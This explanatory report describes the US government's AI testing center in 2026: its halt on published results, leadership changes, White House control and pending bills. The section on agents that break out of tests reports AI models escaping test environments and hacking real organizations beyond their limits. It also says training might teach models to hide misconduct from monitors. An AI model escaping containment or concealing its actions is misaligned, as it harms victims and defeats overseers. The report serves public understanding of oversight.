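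UK AISI's advantage may come partly from personal ties. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The taskforce connects the center to the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies that know how to test models, but the officials who decided about Fable and GPT-5.6 came mostly from the White House and the Treasury, neither of which was a founding member of the taskforce.

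## The halt to published results and the White House's closer control

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials and reported that the halt would last while the government implemented the order. CAISI continued testing models and coordinating with other agencies in private.

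The order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in judging models. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Those officials already resented Cairncross's influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that numerous agencies contributed to Trump's AI policy and were "working closely together".

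Implementing the order was a temporary reason for the halt. The White House announced on 3 August that the order's testing framework was complete, though it kept the text secret. If the unfinished framework had been the only obstacle, the center could have resumed publishing in August, but in November the Associated Press still described it as having stopped publishing. Officials may consider the order only partly implemented, or they may have had other reasons from the start.

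In July, despite the halt, the center released its findings on GLM-5.2 and, with its British partner, on Kimi K3. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or approved those two reports individually.

Congress began asking questions in August. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to ask why the center had no permanent leader and why it had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek had covered (Khanna, 2026). His complaint about publishing is narrower than the Associated Press's and has a different explanation, since he cited reporting that connected the change to the lack of a permanent leader (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026).

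Ten days earlier, five Democratic senators had written to the administration about the restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. They asked how the administration decides to limit access to a model and wanted an answer within 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

### Three leaders in four months

The center was poorly placed to resist these instructions because its leadership kept changing. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director in April 2026, and the White House forced him out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cited a Washington Post report that the White House did so after realizing he had worked at Anthropic. The Hindustan Times and Transformer also connected his removal to the administration's feud with the company, though all these reports may rely on the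 same few sources.

The feud is a better explanation than a worry about conflicts of interest. A former Anthropic employee might have such a conflict, since the center tests models from Anthropic and its rivals. But a general worry about former employees of AI companies would also have applied to Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and he was still the center's head of AI safety in July, according to Transformer.

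Chris Fall replaced Burns that month. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, which oversees five of the ten laboratories in the taskforce, and had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). He resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. A department official indicated that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim, Bennet reported, although NIST had called Fall simply "CAISI Director" in its May announcement.

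NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head of the center and still held both jobs in November. A leader who also runs NIST has less time to persuade other agencies to join the center's tests.

By then Cairncross was also leaving. The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, would replace him. A person familiar with the change said Trump thought Cairncross could not do the job effectively. There is no public sign that his departure ended the halt.

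### A new force and an informal reporting line

By October the center had its third name, CAISSI. Trump had ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and in documents not required by statute, ExecutiveGov reported. The NSA's AI Security Center and a NIST consortium changed their names in the same way, so the new name is weak evidence about the center's standing.

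On 4 October Trump announced a more significant change, the Super Intelligence Force. He wrote that it would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with critical infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the force, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also a member. It is meant to carry out a voluntary safety accord between the White House and six AI developers. Clayton may let industry leaders set up an organization to regulate themselves (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

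In the spring Cairncross had proposed a new evaluation center inside Clayton's office. The force gives Clayton a leading role on AI, but its announced work is coordination, and the administration has not said that the force will test models. The force could still draw attention away from TRAINS. Most agencies that found something alarming in a model would probably take it to Clayton, the president's intelligence chief, rather than to a small office with an acting head.

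CISA has been a member of the taskforce since its founding, but it was missing from public discussion of the new force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that experts thought its absence could hurt the force's work with critical infrastructure operators. CISA may have had a role out of public view. It was still working with the NSA, since the two agencies issued joint documents in October and December.

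On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The sources did not publicly identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. In October CNA had run a story headlined *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The headline is consistent with the Associated Press's account, although moving staff would be a bigger change than informal reporting.

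The center remains part of NIST, and therefore of the Commerce Department. It has never been legally independent, although the Associated Press called it an "independent division". The informal arrangement gives the center a second set of superiors, with no published order that members of Congress could read or object to.

Supporters argue that closer ties could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give some support to this argument, because people close to the president decided what to do about Fable while the center's tests apparently counted for little. Testers who brief those people directly would be harder to ignore. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, already supported more funding. He told a House hearing in July that the center needed resources to recruit people who could earn much more in private companies, according to FedScoop's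 *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Critics feared that closer ties would politicize the center's work, and that officials could change or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. This would be easier while the results are secret, because if a test found that a model could help make a weapon and an official asked for a milder summary, only those involved would know about the original.

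### Whether the results should be secret

Officials have said little publicly to defend the halt, so the case for secrecy has to be inferred from their actions and from how the tests work.

Part of the reason is that published results can help attackers. If the center reported which jailbreak got past a model's safeguards, or where in a simulated attack the model needed help, a criminal could use that information immediately. Nuclear and biological results are even more sensitive. Cairncross and Bessent presumably had risks like these in mind when they pushed to give security more weight.

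Another argument is that developers share more in confidence. They voluntarily lend the center unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and a company might stop if it expected a bad score to appear in the press before its launch.

These arguments are good reasons to withhold some results, but they don't fit the reports that officials stopped very well. Every model assessment the center has published since Trump returned to office was of a Chinese model whose weights were public or about to become public. DeepSeek and Moonshot had not shared anything in confidence, and attackers can download their models and test what they can do. Officials may have had another concern, such as that the reports showed Chinese developers exactly where they trailed, but they have not made that argument in public.

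Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety are of "immense public consequence" and that officials should explain them in public. He thought the choice of Clayton and Michael showed that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the data.

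Republican Senator Ted Budd was more concerned with competition. In *CAISI Letter*, written in June, Budd (2026) asked the administration to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" because it helps American companies that develop models and benchmarks. The five Democratic senators made a similar argument about restrictions on models, writing that customers at home and abroad may switch to Chinese models if the government can cut off access through a "black-box" process.

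Budd's qualification and the senators' offer to accept a classified annex show that these critics accept some secrecy. The disagreement is mostly about aggregate scores, methods and the reasons for decisions, which the center could usually publish without helping an attacker.

Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes. When Eric Hartford accused CAISI of bias against DeepSeek, readers could check his complaints against the scores. They could also rely on the scores instead of Lutnick's boast about American dominance, which is all they would have had if the results had been secret.

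Private evaluators are a partial substitute, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted them. But the Associated Press noted that the companies can limit what these evaluators see and can stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role was left for government testing if companies arrange their own. One answer is that the government doesn't depend on the developer's money, though it still needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

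Britain has shown one way to publish test results while protecting developers' confidentiality. UK AISI tested Astra before release, and OpenAI included the institute's findings in the document published with the model, so publishing them could not spoil the launch. The same arrangement would work for the center's unclassified tests if the developer agreed and the White House allowed it.

### Guidance on agents that break out of tests

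On 16 October the center, the NSA's security center and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

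The agencies defined a new kind of event, the "SI control incident", in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set. The source of the trouble is the AI system itself, rather than someone attacking a computer system as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A "near-miss" is an event that could easily have become a control incident.

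If an agent solving a hacking puzzle finds an internet connection that the testers left open by mistake, and uses it to break into a real company in search of the answer, that is a control incident. It is not a control incident if the agent breaks in because an attacker hid instructions in a web page, since the agencies count an adversary's instructions as instructions. The two cases can look identical to the victim, but developers need to tell them apart because the fixes differ. After a hijacking, the agent has to learn to ignore instructions from strangers, while after a control incident the developer has to find out why the agent went beyond its task.

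Under the practices National Law Review described, developers should assume that agents will often find gaps in the controls, give agents as little access as possible, monitor their reasoning as well as their actions, and keep records detailed enough to reconstruct each step. If an agent escapes, developers should shut it down, pause similar agents, and restart only after checking that the new controls would have caught the escape. They should also be careful about what the model learns from the incident, since training that punishes it for getting caught might teach it to hide better.

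The agencies also warned against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had told Congress that month that companies relied almost entirely on AI monitors because people could not read through so much data.

The document is good evidence that three of the taskforce's members still worked together in October. ExecutiveGov reported that the center drew on its experience of running secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards, which the NSA and CISA would want. The agencies also told developers to send legally required cybersecurity reports to CISA, after which developers can volunteer information about the agent's behavior to both the center and the NSA. The center and the NSA could then build tests from the same incidents, as UK AISI did when it based its test of Astra on real attacks.

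There is no sign that the taskforce organized this work. ExecutiveGov and National Law Review described three agencies working directly with one another, and the feedback ExecutiveGov mentioned came from a NIST consortium group that studies how to monitor and contain agents. The agencies had a separate reason to cooperate, because under the 2025 AI Action Plan, NIST was to include AI in existing guidance on incident response. The practices also concern how companies contain their agents, while the taskforce deals with whether models have dangerous abilities.

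The October document shows that the center could still publish guidance under its own name, so the halt apparently applied only to findings about particular models.

### The statement on cryptography

On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about what frontier models can do in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. American AI developers had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed these with the companies and concluded that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers, a publication about the payments industry.

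The agencies did not identify the affected systems, which is sensible if they are still in use but makes the reassurance hard to interpret. The threat could be immediate but limited to an old system that a few utilities still use, or it could involve a flaw in a common system that would take years to exploit. The agencies urged companies to speed up their security upgrades because they expected criminals and foreign adversaries to get these capabilities eventually.

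The assessment came from the White House's cyber office and two security agencies. No part of the Commerce Department, including NIST and the center, was among the issuers. This is more surprising than the center's absence from Executive Order 14409, because NIST sets federal cryptographic standards and published its first standards for resisting quantum computers in 2024. NIST's cryptographers may have helped without signing, and the center may have tested the models involved.

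The statement also shows a little of how the government now judges dangerous capabilities. Officials heard from the companies, assessed the danger with them and published the conclusion without the evidence. This work is close to what the taskforce was set up to do, and the NSA and CISA are both members. But The Paypers' account does not mention the taskforce, and the cyber director's office was not a founding member.

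### The last public sign of the taskforce

The latest public evidence that the taskforce still functions appears to be NIST's short-lived announcement of 5 May 2026, which mentioned regular feedback. NIST had updated the taskforce's founding notice the day before, but that notice did not mention meetings.

Later evidence is indirect. The center was reportedly still coordinating with other agencies in June. In July two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was testing models as before, but Transformer also wrote that coordinating federal agencies on AI risks was only "theoretically" the center's job. The October practices show that three members cooperated on one document.

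The taskforce may therefore still meet every month, or it may exist only as a mailing list. The silence since May is only weak evidence that it has stopped, because a body that discusses classified tests has little reason to announce its meetings, and after June the center was under instruction not to publish its findings. The silence is slightly stronger evidence that the taskforce has lost importance, since the October and December documents could naturally have mentioned it and did not.

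The taskforce has "AI" in its name, so officials may have renamed it under Trump's order on terminology. Outsiders searching for it might not recognize a new name.

### What Congress might write into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's current responsibilities into law and double its budget, which has not changed for three years. The House Science Committee voted unanimously for Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the center, H.R. 9363, which appears to be the same act. Obernolte told Kratsios at the July hearing that the center would need closer to $100 million, which would put it slightly ahead of its British counterpart. FedScoop reported that he had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because the center's needs were still uncertain.

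The act's transfer study would consider moving the center to another Commerce office or making it a separate agency within the department. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety.

Moving the center to the Energy Department would change the taskforce most. Its chair would belong to the same department as the nuclear laboratories, so joint tests of AI models for nuclear risks would need no agreement between departments. But the center would lose some of the neutrality that makes companies willing to give it access to their models.

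The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would move the center out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. The center would license and oversee private organizations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The licensing role would give the center its first legal power over the industry, although its staff might spend more time supervising auditors and less time testing. By July the draft had little chance of passing as a whole because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws. Its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

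In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They wanted agencies to test models more rigorously, including for the ability to escape test environments. The administration could begin some of this without new legislation, but Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory approval of models.

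None of these proposals is known to include the taskforce or to require other agencies to take part in it. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.
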